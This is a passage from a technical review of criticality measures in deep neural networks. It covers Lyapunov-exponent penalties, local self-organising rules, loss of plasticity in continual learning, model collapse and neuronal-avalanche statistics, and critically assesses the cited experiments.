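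This is a lower bound, and real classifiers probably need more. Photos of two dog breeds may differ in small details while their backgrounds differ greatly, so the network has to amplify some directions and ignore others. Still, the calculation gives no reason to expect the best Λ to be 1. All 80 models have Λ above 1, so they react more strongly to some tiny changes than this simple estimate requires. That fits the sensitivity explanation, and these strong reactions to tiny changes are also why adversarial attacks work.

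Among the successful ImageNet classifiers in the survey, the more accurate ones tend to be less sensitive to small changes in the image. Every model has λ > 0, however, so the data can't show whether accuracy peaks at λ = 0 or keeps rising as λ falls below it. Locating an optimum requires deliberately moving networks with the same design and data to the critical point and below it. Vock and Meisel later tried this with much smaller classifiers.

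## Experiments that hold networks near the critical point

Vock and Meisel have changed λ in two ways to test whether accuracy depends on it. In 2025 they added a term to the loss that pulls λ toward a chosen value. In 2026 they let each neuron adjust its own incoming weights, without measuring λ. Both methods bring a network close to λ = 0, but the loss term raised accuracy on handwritten digits and the weight adjustment lowered it.

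### Putting λ into the loss

The 2025 method trains the network on

loss = cross-entropy + α(λ_target − λ)²

where λ_target is the desired exponent and α sets the strength of the pull. The second term is zero when λ is at the target and grows on both sides of it.

Gradient descent has to know how this term responds to each weight w, so it needs the derivative of the largest singular value Λ. Let v be the input direction that the network stretches most and u the direction in which the result leaves the network, both of length 1. Then Λ = u · Jv, and

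∂λ/∂w = (1/(LΛ)) × u · (∂J/∂w)v

A change in w also rotates u and v slightly, but the rotation has no first-order effect because v is already the direction of greatest stretching.

The most computationally demanding part is ∂J/∂w. J consists of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, so ∂J/∂w consists of second derivatives. A weight affects J directly, as a factor in the product of layers, and indirectly, by shifting the summed inputs of later neurons and therefore the slopes of their activation curves. The software computes both effects by running backpropagation twice, first from the outputs to the input to obtain J, then back through that whole calculation to the weights.

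An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. With ten outputs, the penalty takes about eleven times as much work, because it needs a forward pass, ten backward passes to compute J, and then backpropagation through all eleven. The factor is about three with two outputs and about a thousand with 1,000. Power iteration avoids this growth by finding u and v first. The software then treats them as fixed and differentiates u · Jv, which takes a few extra passes for any number of outputs. Vock and Meisel expect their measures to work for large language models, but a penalty at that scale would need a shortcut like this.

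### Handwritten digits

Vock and Meisel first tested the penalty on MNIST, using a tanh network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 neurons. They trained it for 200 epochs from four common kinds of random starting weights, with and without the penalty. With cross-entropy alone, λ was above zero for all four. With the penalty, λ stayed near zero and average test accuracy over the last ten epochs was significantly higher in every case.

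They then tried target λ values of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, each with seven values of α between 0.01 and 500. Accuracy peaked near λ = 0 when α was moderate. This goes further than the survey of 80 image classifiers, which had no models below the critical point.

However, the experiment covered only a short range of λ below zero. If the output layer counts as a third layer, λ = −0.2 corresponds to Λ = 0.55. The experiment doesn't show what happens at Λ = 0.1, which the previous section's estimate for ImageNet photographs suggests could still be enough to separate classes.

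The effect was also small. Vock and Meisel fitted a regression to 105 runs that averaged 98.48% accuracy. The coefficient of λ was −0.20 percentage points, presumably per standard deviation, a difference of 20 of the 10,000 test images. Their main text calls this predictor |λ|, but the formula and table in the supplement list λ. If the predictor is |λ|, accuracy falls with distance from the critical point, but if it is λ, the fit shows only that less sensitive networks are more accurate.

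### Would any penalty on the Jacobian do?

Vock and Meisel compared the λ penalty only with plain cross-entropy, not with other regularisers such as the older penalties on J. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) tested several of these older penalties on 2,000 MNIST digits. Penalising the Jacobian of the logits worked somewhat better than penalising that of the probabilities, and a random projection of J, which takes far less computation, worked as well as the whole matrix. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) also used random projections, which add the same amount of computation however many classes there are. On MNIST, the projections and the exact calculation gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm.

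These penalties have no target value and shrink J as far as the cross-entropy allows. The λ penalty pushes in the same direction when λ is above zero, but it pushes λ back up when λ is below zero. Comparing the two penalties at λ below zero would therefore test whether λ = 0 is special, and better performance with the λ penalty there would be good evidence that it is.

The λ penalty may also work partly by limiting the logits. Like label smoothing, this could improve accuracy without changing how the hidden layers pass on signals.

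### Exponents in networks with continuous depth

Kuehn and Wöhrer also controlled the exponent during training, but in the continuous-depth networks known as neural ODEs. A final linear layer turns the activity at the end of the run into a classification. The task was to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane, with 4,000 training points and a squared-error loss. They ran each network for 10 units of time and added this term to the loss:

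γ × average of max(λ(0, T₁), 0.05)

Here γ is the penalty strength and λ(0, T₁) is the maximum exponent over the first T₁ units of time. An exponent below 0.05 contributes no gradient, so the penalty suppresses growth without raising low exponents.

When T₁ covered the whole run, the exponents fell by almost the same amount everywhere, but the map of predicted classes hardly changed because the final layer compensated for the smaller changes in activity.

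Penalising only the early part of the run had more effect. Kuehn and Wöhrer chose this because they had found that most of the straightening of the curved boundary between the classes happens early. They used T₁ = 2 for a network that follows the same equation throughout, and T₁ = 6 for one that switches between five sets of weights. In both, the ridge of high exponents near the centre of the plane blurred or disappeared. The strip of points where the network's prediction was uncertain widened, and the network still classified the data accurately.

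A short T₁ also saves computation. Training again needs double backpropagation, and the extra work grows with the square of T₁, so T₁ = 2 takes about a twenty-fifth of the extra work of T₁ = 10.

Kuehn and Wöhrer argue that the wider strip makes the network more robust, because an adversarial attack is more likely to end in a region of low confidence, where it is easier to detect. The argument is reasonable, but they support it only with maps of the plane and do not report how often attacks succeed. They leave image classifiers for future work. They also mention an earlier use of the same idea, a 2023 method called gradient flossing, which periodically regularises the exponents of recurrent networks to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding.

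### Two thousand tasks in a row

A network that trains on one task after another often gets worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which the network gets worse at old tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, introduced Continual ImageNet to test whether networks keep their ability to learn. Each task is to distinguish two ImageNet classes. The network trains on 600 small images of each class, is tested on 100 others of each, and then moves on to another pair. The 1,000 classes give 499,500 possible pairs. A ReLU network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers scored 89% on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

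Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. It scores each neuron by multiplying its typical activity by the total size of its outgoing weights, and occasionally replaces a few low-scoring neurons with new ones whose outgoing weights are zero. Networks trained this way appear to stay plastic indefinitely.

Vock and Meisel repeated the experiment for 2,000 tasks and tracked λ. Under plain backpropagation, λ rose far above zero as accuracy fell. As continual backpropagation replaced more neurons, λ stayed closer to zero and accuracy improved. The λ penalty reached the same accuracy without replacing any neurons. When they plotted accuracy against λ, both methods fell on a single curve. They concluded that distance from the critical point causes the loss of plasticity.

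The single curve stops short of the critical point. With the strongest penalties, λ came closest to zero but accuracy dropped slightly. Vock and Meisel suggest that such strong penalties overwrite what the network has learned, and note that a perfectly critical network could perform badly.

The regression for this test covers 18 combinations of target and strength, with an average accuracy of 86.6%. The coefficient of λ is −0.24 points, which is small beside the 12 points that plain training lost in the original benchmark. This suggests that avoiding very high exponents matters much more than keeping them exactly at zero. The p-values are too low because they were calculated as if the 36,000 results were independent, although successive tasks share a network.

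In the benchmark, Dohare and colleagues reset the output layer's weights to zero at every change of task, which complicates the use of λ. If Vock and Meisel kept this step, J is zero when a new task begins, and λ is minus infinity whether the network is healthy or damaged. At the end of a task, λ includes output weights that are about to be reset. Only the hidden layers' weights carry over to the next task, so an exponent measured up to the last hidden layer would be more informative.

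### Other explanations for lost plasticity

Both remedies probably limit weight growth, so the single curve could also arise if weight growth damages plasticity and raises λ as a side effect. Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, substantially eased the loss of plasticity, particularly in combination with small random changes to the weights, neither of which targets a critical point.

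Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, explain why growing weights might be harmful. In a trained layer, the largest singular values tend to grow faster than the smallest. The gradients for different examples then point in fewer directions, which leaves the network with fewer ways to change. To counter this, they keep the largest singular value of every layer close to 1.

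They also give a tiny example in which plasticity disappears on the subcritical side. A ReLU network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with the weights

W(1) = diag(1, a), W(2) = (0, a)

where a is small. The network has learned to output 0 for the input (1, 0). The next task is to output 1 for the input (0, 1). At a = 0.01, the output is 0.0001 and the gradients for the two weights that matter are only about 0.01, although the error is almost 1, so learning starts very slowly. Λ at this input is a², or 0.0001, so λ is far below zero. Supercritical drift therefore can't be the only way to lose plasticity, although it may be the usual one on Continual ImageNet.

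Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026) argue in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* that each layer has to preserve disturbances by itself, even if the input-output Jacobian is perfect. For example, a chain of two neurons with weights 10 and 0.1 and no activation functions passes on its input unchanged, so Λ = 1 and λ = 0, just as if both weights were 1. For an input of 1 and an output error of e, the gradient for each weight is e times the other weight, which gives 0.1e for the first weight and 10e for the second. Any step size small enough for the second weight barely moves the first. When both weights are 1, both gradients are e.

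Rosseau and colleagues therefore penalise singular values that differ from 1 in every layer's weight matrix. The penalty needs no second derivatives of the network's output, and it added a few percent to the training time in their experiments. It can revive ReLU neurons that have stopped responding, because it acts on their weights even when they get no gradient from the task. The team tested the penalty on sequences of up to 1,000 tasks with scrambled pixels or shuffled labels, and on 200 tasks with random labels. It consistently matched or outperformed earlier remedies, including spectral regularisation and resetting dormant neurons. They did not test the λ penalty, so the two penalties have not been compared directly.

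| Method | What it controls | Target |
|---|---|---|
| λ penalty | Largest singular value of J | 1, if the target exponent is 0 |
| Ordinary Jacobian penalty | All singular values of J | 0 |
| Spectral regularisation | Largest singular value of each weight matrix | 1 |
| Isometry penalty | All singular values of each weight matrix | 1 |

Other researchers look at the curvature of the loss, which determines how the gradient changes as the weights move. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that most meaningful directions of curvature have vanished by the time a failing network starts a new task, which makes gradient descent ineffective. Their remedy combines L2 penalties with a term that keeps hidden activity varied. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) also used Continual ImageNet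 and found that regularisation can keep the error at the end of each task constant. *SingularClip* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including capacity lost when a network's training targets keep changing.

These explanations overlap because large weights affect Λ, the gradients and the curvature together. Showing that λ is the cause would require an experiment that changes λ without changing the hidden-layer weights, or changes those weights without changing λ. Rescaling the logits would be one way to do the first.

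### An autoencoder trained on its own output

A later version of the 2025 paper adds a test of model collapse, the decline of models that train on data generated by other models. The test follows the set-up of Shumailov and colleagues, who described the problem in 2024, and uses a variational autoencoder. The encoder turns an image into the means and variances of 20 random numbers, and the decoder turns a draw of those numbers into an image. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a term that pulls the 20 numbers toward a standard normal distribution. After training, the decoder can generate new images from 20 numbers drawn from that distribution.

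The first generation trained on MNIST. Each later generation, up to the 40th, trained for 30 epochs on images produced by the one before it. Vock and Meisel measured λ for the decoder and for each of the encoder's two outputs. To judge the images, they trained a small classifier to recognise digits in the reconstructions.

Under standard training, the exponents started slightly above zero, approached zero around generations 15 to 25, then dropped abruptly below it. At that point the pixels almost stopped varying from image to image and classifier accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. With the λ penalty on all three mappings, the exponents stayed near zero and classifier accuracy was 94.7% after 40 generations. Vock and Meisel interpret the collapse as a critical transition to the subcritical regime, similar to abrupt shifts in ecosystems and financial markets.

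The difference between 10% and 94.7% is by far the largest effect in any of these experiments, and it leaves little doubt that the penalty prevents this kind of collapse. It is weaker evidence that a loss of criticality causes the collapse. A decoder that produces the same image from every code has J = 0, so its λ is minus infinity. The fall in λ and the loss of variation are therefore expected to coincide, because they are two measurements of the same event.

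The way the untreated autoencoder collapsed also fits poorly with the idea that λ = 0 is optimal. As its reconstructions got steadily worse over the generations, its exponents moved toward zero, so it was closest to the critical point just before it failed.

A simpler explanation is that carrying information in the 20 numbers increases the second term of the loss, so training favors it only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more. As the generated images become more alike, using these numbers reduces the error by less, until ignoring them gives a lower loss. The λ penalty prevents this because it grows without limit as λ falls. A smaller weight on the second term might have a similar effect.

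Keeping real data in the training set is another obvious remedy. Suppose, as a rough model, that each generation reproduces 90% of the spread of its training images. After 40 generations on purely generated data, only 1.5% of the original spread is left. If half the training images are always original ones, the variance in generation n + 1, as a fraction of the original, is

v(n+1) = 0.81 × (0.5 + 0.5 v(n))

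which settles at 0.68, or 83% of the original spread. Even if only a tenth of the images are original, the spread settles at about 55%. Real collapse is more abrupt than this model, but the reason the remedy works is the same, since the original images keep supplying the variation that each generation loses. Vock and Meisel compare their penalty only with training on purely generated images, so it's unclear whether it adds anything when real data are available. It could be most useful when they are not.

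### A rule that each neuron follows

The 2026 method, from *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, never computes J. Vock and Meisel took the idea from models of biological networks in which quiet neurons gain connections and busy ones lose them. The rule repeats these steps:

1. Run a batch of 32 images through the network and compute the standard deviation of each neuron's value across the batch.
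2. Compute the average standard deviation of the input pixels and use it as a threshold, T.
3. Choose half the neurons in each layer at random. Call a neuron active if its standard deviation is at least T, and inactive otherwise.
4. Choose 1% of each of these neurons' incoming weights at random. If the neuron is active, move them toward zero by a fixed step c. If it is inactive, move them away from zero by c.

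The rule uses no labels and no gradients.

Vock and Meisel tested the rule on networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 neurons. They multiplied the random starting weights by a factor m, which ranged from 0.25 (subcritical) to 2.0 (supercritical), then ran MNIST images through the networks for 20 epochs with c = 0.001. Each batch changed about 0.5% of the weights, so a typical weight was adjusted about 190 times. These adjustments could add up to 0.19, almost twice the largest starting weight at m = 2.0.

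All the networks ended with σ = 1, λ near 0 and the same average weight size. The rule nearly guarantees σ = 1 because it pushes every neuron, including the output neurons, toward the activity of the input.

The rule doesn't use λ, but random weights make λ ≈ 0 likely. The rule changes randomly chosen weights by a fixed amount, so the weights stay close to random. A random network stretches disturbances in all input directions by about the same amount. If each output also varies across images about as much as a pixel does, every row of J has a length of roughly 1. The ten rows are nearly perpendicular, so Λ is also roughly 1. Taking the logarithm of Λ and dividing by the number of layers to get λ shrinks any remaining difference.

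This argument fails for trained weights, because training gives the network preferred directions. Holding λ near zero during training is therefore a harder test of the rule.

### Adding gradient descent

For that test, Vock and Meisel trained networks with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST and applied the rule after every gradient update, trying five values of c from 0.00001 to 0.001. They report starting weights in the range ±0.005, probably a misprint for the ±0.05 used elsewhere in the paper. With such small weights, signals would shrink about tenfold at every layer, and plain gradient descent could hardly have learned anything.

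Without the rule, λ rose steadily and the network became increasingly supercritical. In the narrow networks of Storm and colleagues, by contrast, the exponents ended up centred near zero. Larger values of c held λ lower, and the largest kept it near zero throughout training. But accuracy was highest without the rule and fell as c increased.

To find out why, Vock and Meisel compared the direction of each gradient update with that of the correction that followed it, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was slightly negative and became more so as c increased. They conclude that the two processes have different goals and partly undo each other's changes, and they propose adding a signal about the network's performance to the local rule. The 2025 method instead combines both goals in a single loss, so each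 update can take both into account.

| | λ penalty (2025) | Local rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Network on MNIST | Hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 | Nine hidden layers of 1,000 |
| What it controls | λ, through J | Each neuron's spread across a batch |
| λ without the method | Above zero | Rises further above zero |
| Accuracy near λ = 0 | Higher than plain training | Lower than plain training |

The explanation is plausible, but the rule might also harm accuracy for a more specific reason, which is that it changes weights without regard to their usefulness. With c = 0.001, each weight gets about nine adjustments per epoch. If they all go in the same direction, they add up to more than a third of a typical starting weight of about 0.025. Multiplying all the weights into a layer by a common factor would also adjust its activity but keep the pattern that the layer has learned.

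The other reason is that the rule limits the logits. Suppose T is 0.4 and a classifier gives the correct class a logit that exceeds the other nine, which are equal, by a fixed gap. Each output then has the high value for about a tenth of the images, so its standard deviation is 0.3 times the gap. A standard deviation of 0.4 requires a gap of about 1.3, which gives the correct class a probability of only about 30%. Cross-entropy training keeps widening the gap and the rule keeps narrowing it, which may account for some of the negative cosine similarity.

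The λ penalty restricts the network much less. It limits how quickly the logits can change around each image, and two digit images whose pixels have a spread of 0.4 are about 16 apart. If Λ = 1 all along the line between them, the logits could change by up to 16, which is enough to classify both images with probability close to 1.

The two results are therefore compatible, and they show that λ = 0 guarantees neither a gain nor a loss in accuracy, which also depends on how the network reaches that point. The networks also differ in depth and width, so the first step toward separating these effects would be to apply both methods to the same network. Exempting the output layer from the local rule would also help. If accuracy then recovered while the hidden layers stayed near the critical point, the limit on the logits would be the likely cause of the loss.

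## Avalanches as a stricter test of criticality

In physics, a critical point is the boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour, and a network can have σ = 1 or λ = 0 without being at one. Rescaling the logits of a trained classifier is enough to produce either value. In a phase transition, behaviour changes as a setting such as the weight variance V varies, and the change becomes sharper as the system gets larger. σ and λ describe one network at one setting, so neither value alone can establish a phase transition.

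σ is also an average over activity that fluctuates. Du, Liardi and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Information Metric as a model-free measure of proximity to criticality*, simulated a spiking network and a whole-brain model with known critical points and tracked the ratio of activity between successive time steps. The ratio spent the least time near 1 when the system was at its critical point, where activity fluctuated most.

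### What physicists look for

Physicists therefore study individual events as well as averages. The lecture notes *Crackling Noise and Avalanches* cover systems that respond in bursts, such as tearing paper and earthquakes. Small events far outnumber large ones in these systems, and event sizes typically follow a power law, meaning the probability of an event falls as a fixed power of its size.

Branching processes show how this relates to criticality. di Santo, Villegas and colleagues (2016), in *A simple unified view of branching process statistics*, consider a process in which each active unit can trigger up to two others. In terms of σ, their formula for the probability of a large avalanche of size S is proportional to

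S^(−3/2) × (1 − (1 − σ)²)^S

At σ = 1 the second factor equals 1, so only the power law remains. Doubling S then always divides the probability by about 2.8, so no avalanche size is typical. At σ = 0.9 the second factor is 0.99^S, which makes avalanches much larger than a cutoff of about 100 rare. At σ = 0.99 the cutoff is about 10,000.

Durations should also follow a power law, and the size and duration exponents should be consistent with the rate at which average size grows with duration. Finally, an avalanche's profile is its height at each moment from start to finish, and the average profiles of short and long avalanches should lie on one curve after rescaling.

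### Avalanches in random tanh networks

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to deep networks. It measures signal strength in each layer as √q, where q is the average squared summed input. An avalanche is a run of layers in which the strength stays above its value at the input. Its duration is the number of those layers, and its size is the excess over the input value, summed over those layers.

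The main experiment used untrained tanh networks with 3,000 layers, between 25 and 1,000 neurons per layer, and no thresholds. For each width, Ghavasieh and colleagues collected about four million avalanches, drawing new random weights after every 5,000 inputs. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations over more than two. The exponents extrapolated to infinite width were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration.

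These numbers determine how size should grow with duration. An exponent of 1.53 means that the share of avalanches lasting longer than D layers falls as D^(−0.53). An exponent of 1.34 means that the share larger than S falls as S^(−0.34). If the longest avalanches are also the largest, these shares must match, so

S^(−0.34) ∝ D^(−0.53), which gives S ∝ D^(0.53/0.34) = D^1.56

The predicted slope is the duration exponent minus 1, divided by the size exponent minus 1. For the widest networks, the fitted exponents gave a predicted slope of 1.588, while the measured slope was 1.53. Avalanches ten times as long were about 34 times as large, instead of the predicted 39. The agreement is good given how sensitive the prediction is to small errors in the exponents. Changing the size exponent from 1.34 to 1.33 would raise the predicted slope from 1.56 to 1.61.

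The avalanche profiles gave a third estimate of the slope. An avalanche's height should grow with its duration D as D^(slope − 1), so if the slope is 1.5, an avalanche four times as long should be twice as high. Ghavasieh and colleagues searched for the slope that brought the rescaled profiles closest together and found 1.58 ± 0.11.

They had also tuned V for each width to make the distributions as straight as possible on logarithmic axes, so the power laws are partly a result of the tuning. The relation between the exponents is better evidence because they did not tune for it.

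### A random walk through the layers

*Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghavasieh, 2025) proposes a simple mechanism for these avalanches. Because q is an average over a finite number N of neurons in a layer, it deviates randomly from its expected value. For weak signals in a tanh network, each layer multiplies q by a random factor with a spread of about √(2/N), or 4.5% for 1,000 neurons and 28% for 25. The logarithm of q therefore behaves like a random walk, and an avalanche is one excursion above the starting level. For such excursions, theory gives a size exponent of 4/3, a duration exponent of 3/2 and a slope of 3/2, all close to the measured values.

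The walk has no overall drift when V is about 1 + 1/N, which is 1.04 for 25 neurons and 1.001 for 1,000. Ghavasieh and colleagues found values of about 1.03 and 1.001 by scanning.

This mechanism also connects avalanches to the Lyapunov exponent. Weak signals stay on the straight part of the tanh curve, where a signal and a small disturbance grow at the same rate. If the signal has no drift, the long-run growth rate of a disturbance is therefore also zero. In these networks, the avalanche test gives essentially the same critical point as the Lyapunov exponent but requires far more computation.

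Ghavasieh and colleagues assign the tanh networks to the same class as Barkhausen noise, the crackling noise a magnet makes as its magnetisation changes. Experiments on magnets have given exponents of 1.33 ± 0.05 and 1.50 ± 0.07. An ordinary random walk has the same exponents, so this match is weak evidence that the networks and magnets have anything more specific in common. The class also depends on the activation function. Ghavasieh constructed an artificial activation function that instead gives the exponents of a branching process, 3/2 and 2.

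### How strict is the test?

Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated a spiking network far from any transition. Its avalanches had power-law sizes and durations, and their profiles collapsed onto one curve. Only the relation between the exponents failed, since it predicted a slope of 2.64 and the measured slope was 1.50. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (2023) accordingly treats this relation as a stricter test than power laws alone.

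The relation can also hold without criticality, because the derivation above assumed only that both distributions are power laws and that avalanches of a given duration have similar sizes. *Disentangling the critical signatures of neural activity* (2021) makes the same point and describes a model in which the relation holds even though the units do not interact and are driven only from outside.

| System | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Predicted slope | Measured slope |
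|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk (theory) | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Branching process (theory) | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Random tanh networks | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.56 | 1.53 (width 1,000) |
| Spiking network away from a transition | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.50 |
| Units with outside drive only | 1.60 | 1.77 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Villegas, di Santo and colleagues (2019) showed in *Timeseries thresholding and the definition of avalanche size* that a random walk can appear to have the size exponent of a branching process, 3/2, if avalanche size includes the area below the starting level. Ghavasieh and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting that level.

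*A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) suggests that a better way to tell the two cases apart is to change a parameter and see whether the power laws survive. Near a critical point they should soon give way to exponential decay, whereas in a broad phase with long-range correlations they should persist. Random tanh networks behave like the first case. The random-walk theory predicts that setting V too low by 0.01 in a network 1,000 neurons wide would cut avalanches off after about 40 layers. Mean-field theory had already established that these networks have a transition at V = 1, so the avalanches confirm a known result. The test would be more informative in networks without such a theory.

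### Why the edge of chaos may be the wrong target

In the second half of their argument, Ghavasieh and colleagues point out that most networks on the edge-of-chaos line train poorly. They propose a different target, the setting at which signal strength responds most to a change in V.

Without thresholds, the settled strength is zero up to V = 1 and then rises as √(½(1 − 1/V)) for V slightly above 1. Going from V = 1.00 to 1.01 raises it from 0 to 0.07, while going from 1.03 to 1.04 adds only 0.018. At infinite width, its sensitivity to V becomes infinite at V = 1. Thresholds keep the settled strength above zero at every V, so the sensitivity has a finite peak, which flattens as the threshold variance B grows.

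This idea comes from neuroscience, where it is called quasi-criticality. *Quasi-Critical Brain Dynamics on a Non-Equilibrium Widom Line* (2014) argues that outside input removes the critical point of a neural network and leaves a line of settings where the response is largest but finite. In *Evidence for quasicritical brain dynamics* (2020), Fosque, Williams-García and colleagues simulated such a network and raised the probability of spontaneous activity from 0.00001 to 0.001. The size exponent fell from 1.69 to 1.57 and the duration exponent from 2.14 to 1.82, but the predicted and measured slopes remained close (1.65 and 1.66 at the lower probability, 1.44 and 1.51 at the higher). In a deep network, thresholds act like spontaneous activity. Large inputs also lower the peak and shift it to larger V, so Ghavasieh and colleagues expect ordinary networks to be quasi-critical at best.

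The line of greatest sensitivity and the edge of chaos meet only at V = 1 and B = 0. In mean-field theory, when B = 0.0001, the edge of chaos is at V ≈ 1.08 and sensitivity is greatest at V ≈ 1.02. When B = 0.0063, the largest value in the experiments, the edge of chaos is at V ≈ 1.36 and sensitivity is greatest at V ≈ 1.15.

Ghavasieh and colleagues then trained tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST, using 25,600 images for 10 epochs. The networks learned over a range of V that started close to the sensitivity peak and extended some distance above it. As B grew, this range narrowed and moved to larger values, and at B = 0.0063 the networks did not learn. With no thresholds, the onset of learning moved closer to V = 1 as the networks got wider. The correlation between the position of the peak and this onset was 0.98 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR10. The logarithm of the peak's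 height correlated less strongly with the width of the trainable range, at 0.83 on MNIST and 0.58 on CIFAR10. All four correlations rest on little data because each value of B supplies only one point. Accuracy was measured on the training images, so it doesn't show how well the networks generalise.

Much of this also follows from the older theory. For 300 layers and B = 0.0001, Schoenholz and colleagues' rule of six correlation depths puts the onset of learning at V ≈ 0.99, close to the sensitivity peak. The two theories give different results at B = 0.0063, where, by the older rule, networks can learn from V ≈ 1.24 upward. Ghavasieh and colleagues used one learning rate and only 2,000 updates there, so some of those networks may just have learned slowly. Longer runs at several learning rates would help settle this. Hayou and colleagues' finding that deeper tanh networks need smaller thresholds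 supports the newer theory.

Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* that the edge of chaos is a genuine transition, even with thresholds. They measure the difference between two signals instead of the strength of one. Signals that become identical at some layer stay identical in all later layers, so this state is absorbing. Near the edge, the difference follows the scaling laws of a known class of phase transitions, and the curves for several activation functions collapse onto one. A network can therefore be critical for differences between inputs without being critical for signal strength.

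Tamai and colleagues nevertheless agree that being on the line isn't enough. On the line, the gap between two inputs shrinks as 1/(κl) after l layers, where κ depends on the position along the line. They argue that training is slow when κ times the depth is too small, and that the output for a new image is almost independent of the image when this product is too large. For 300 layers, the product is about 1 at B = 0.0001 and 13 at B = 0.0063. The argument against large values concerns new images, so it doesn't explain the low training accuracy at large B.

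### Residual networks

Ghavasieh and colleagues also analysed the residual networks ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. They measured avalanches in networks with random weights and excluded training from their analysis, so the results don't show that trained ResNets are critical.

Signal strength varies greatly between the operations in a ResNet, so a single starting level does not work. Ghavasieh and colleagues gave each operation its own level, equal to the average strength there plus up to three standard deviations. The exponents implied a slope of about 2, as in a branching process. However, the power laws were weaker than in the tanh networks, and the largest avalanches deviated from the expected trend. ResNet-18 has only 60 operations by this count, so avalanche durations can span less than two orders of magnitude.

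The layer-specific levels also prevent the avalanches from revealing growth in the average signal, because if the average doubled at every operation, the levels would double too. The test instead detects whether an unusually strong signal stays unusually strong, and skip connections may make this more likely by themselves.

In a second experiment, they varied the scale parameter of batch normalisation and found that sensitivity peaked near 1. They compared this with an earlier study of trained ResNets, which performed well at scales between about 0.1 and 1 and worse above 1. The ResNets' good range lies below the peak, whereas the tanh networks learned above it. A sensitivity peak may therefore mark a boundary of the trainable range without showing which side of it trains well.

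### After training

Ghavasieh and colleagues don't expect trained networks to stay near criticality. A task introduces characteristic scales, such as the size of the difference between two classes, and these pull the network away from scale-free behaviour. They think it matters only that the network starts in a responsive state.

Ghavasieh and colleagues cite work on critical subspaces as a possible refinement. Fontenele, Sooter and colleagues (2024), in *Low-dimensional Criticality Embedded in High-dimensional Awake Brain Dynamics*, found that activity in awake brains can be critical along a few directions, each combining the activity of different neurons, while the many remaining directions are desynchronised. The criticality was visible only at long timescales. A deep network might similarly keep a few directions near zero growth and suppress the rest, in which case a single number for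 the whole network would not reveal them. Ghavasieh and colleagues did not look for such directions.

Ren and Feng ran the closest test on trained networks, measuring avalanches in their recurrent film-review classifiers. In the smallest network, avalanche sizes fell off exponentially early in training and followed a power law with a cutoff at the best epoch. Larger networks stayed subcritical throughout training. The estimated exponent changed substantially with the threshold above which activity counted as active, so little can be concluded from its exact value.

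### What λ and σ do better

σ and λ need little computation and are defined for any trained network. Avalanche statistics need very deep networks and millions of events. In a classifier with ten layers, no avalanche can last longer than ten layers, which is too short a range for a convincing power law.

λ also has a usable gradient, which is why Vock and Meisel could add it to the loss. An exponent fitted to millions of avalanches has no practical counterpart. Ghavasieh and colleagues propose tracking the mismatch between predicted and measured slopes during training, and designing penalties that pull networks toward the sensitive region, but they have not tested either idea.

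Tamai and colleagues' simulations also show that the long-run exponent indicates criticality well in wide random networks. In narrow tanh networks, the exponent stayed below zero at every weight strength they tried. In wider ones, it crossed zero close to the transition that mean-field theory predicts, and its curve was already near the infinite-width result at 50 neurons per layer.

Du and colleagues propose Fisher information as a measure that doesn't require counting avalanches. It measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to a small change in one of its parameters. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, the Fisher information about the mean is 1/s², because a shift is easier to notice when the curve is narrow. In their three simulated systems (a branching process, a spiking network and a whole-brain model), the Fisher information about the control parameter peaked near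 the critical point.

The control parameter of a real brain is unknown, so Du and colleagues also used the observed ratio of activity between time steps. This version peaked at a ratio of 1 whether or not the system was critical, but the peak was tallest and narrowest near the critical point. Its shape could therefore indicate the distance from criticality. In the spiking network, however, the peak hardly changed above the critical point, so its shape did not indicate how supercritical the network was.

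The method needs long, detailed recordings whose statistics don't change over time, and Du and colleagues did not test it on deep networks. A feedforward classifier would be a difficult case, because its layers are its only time steps and each layer has different weights.
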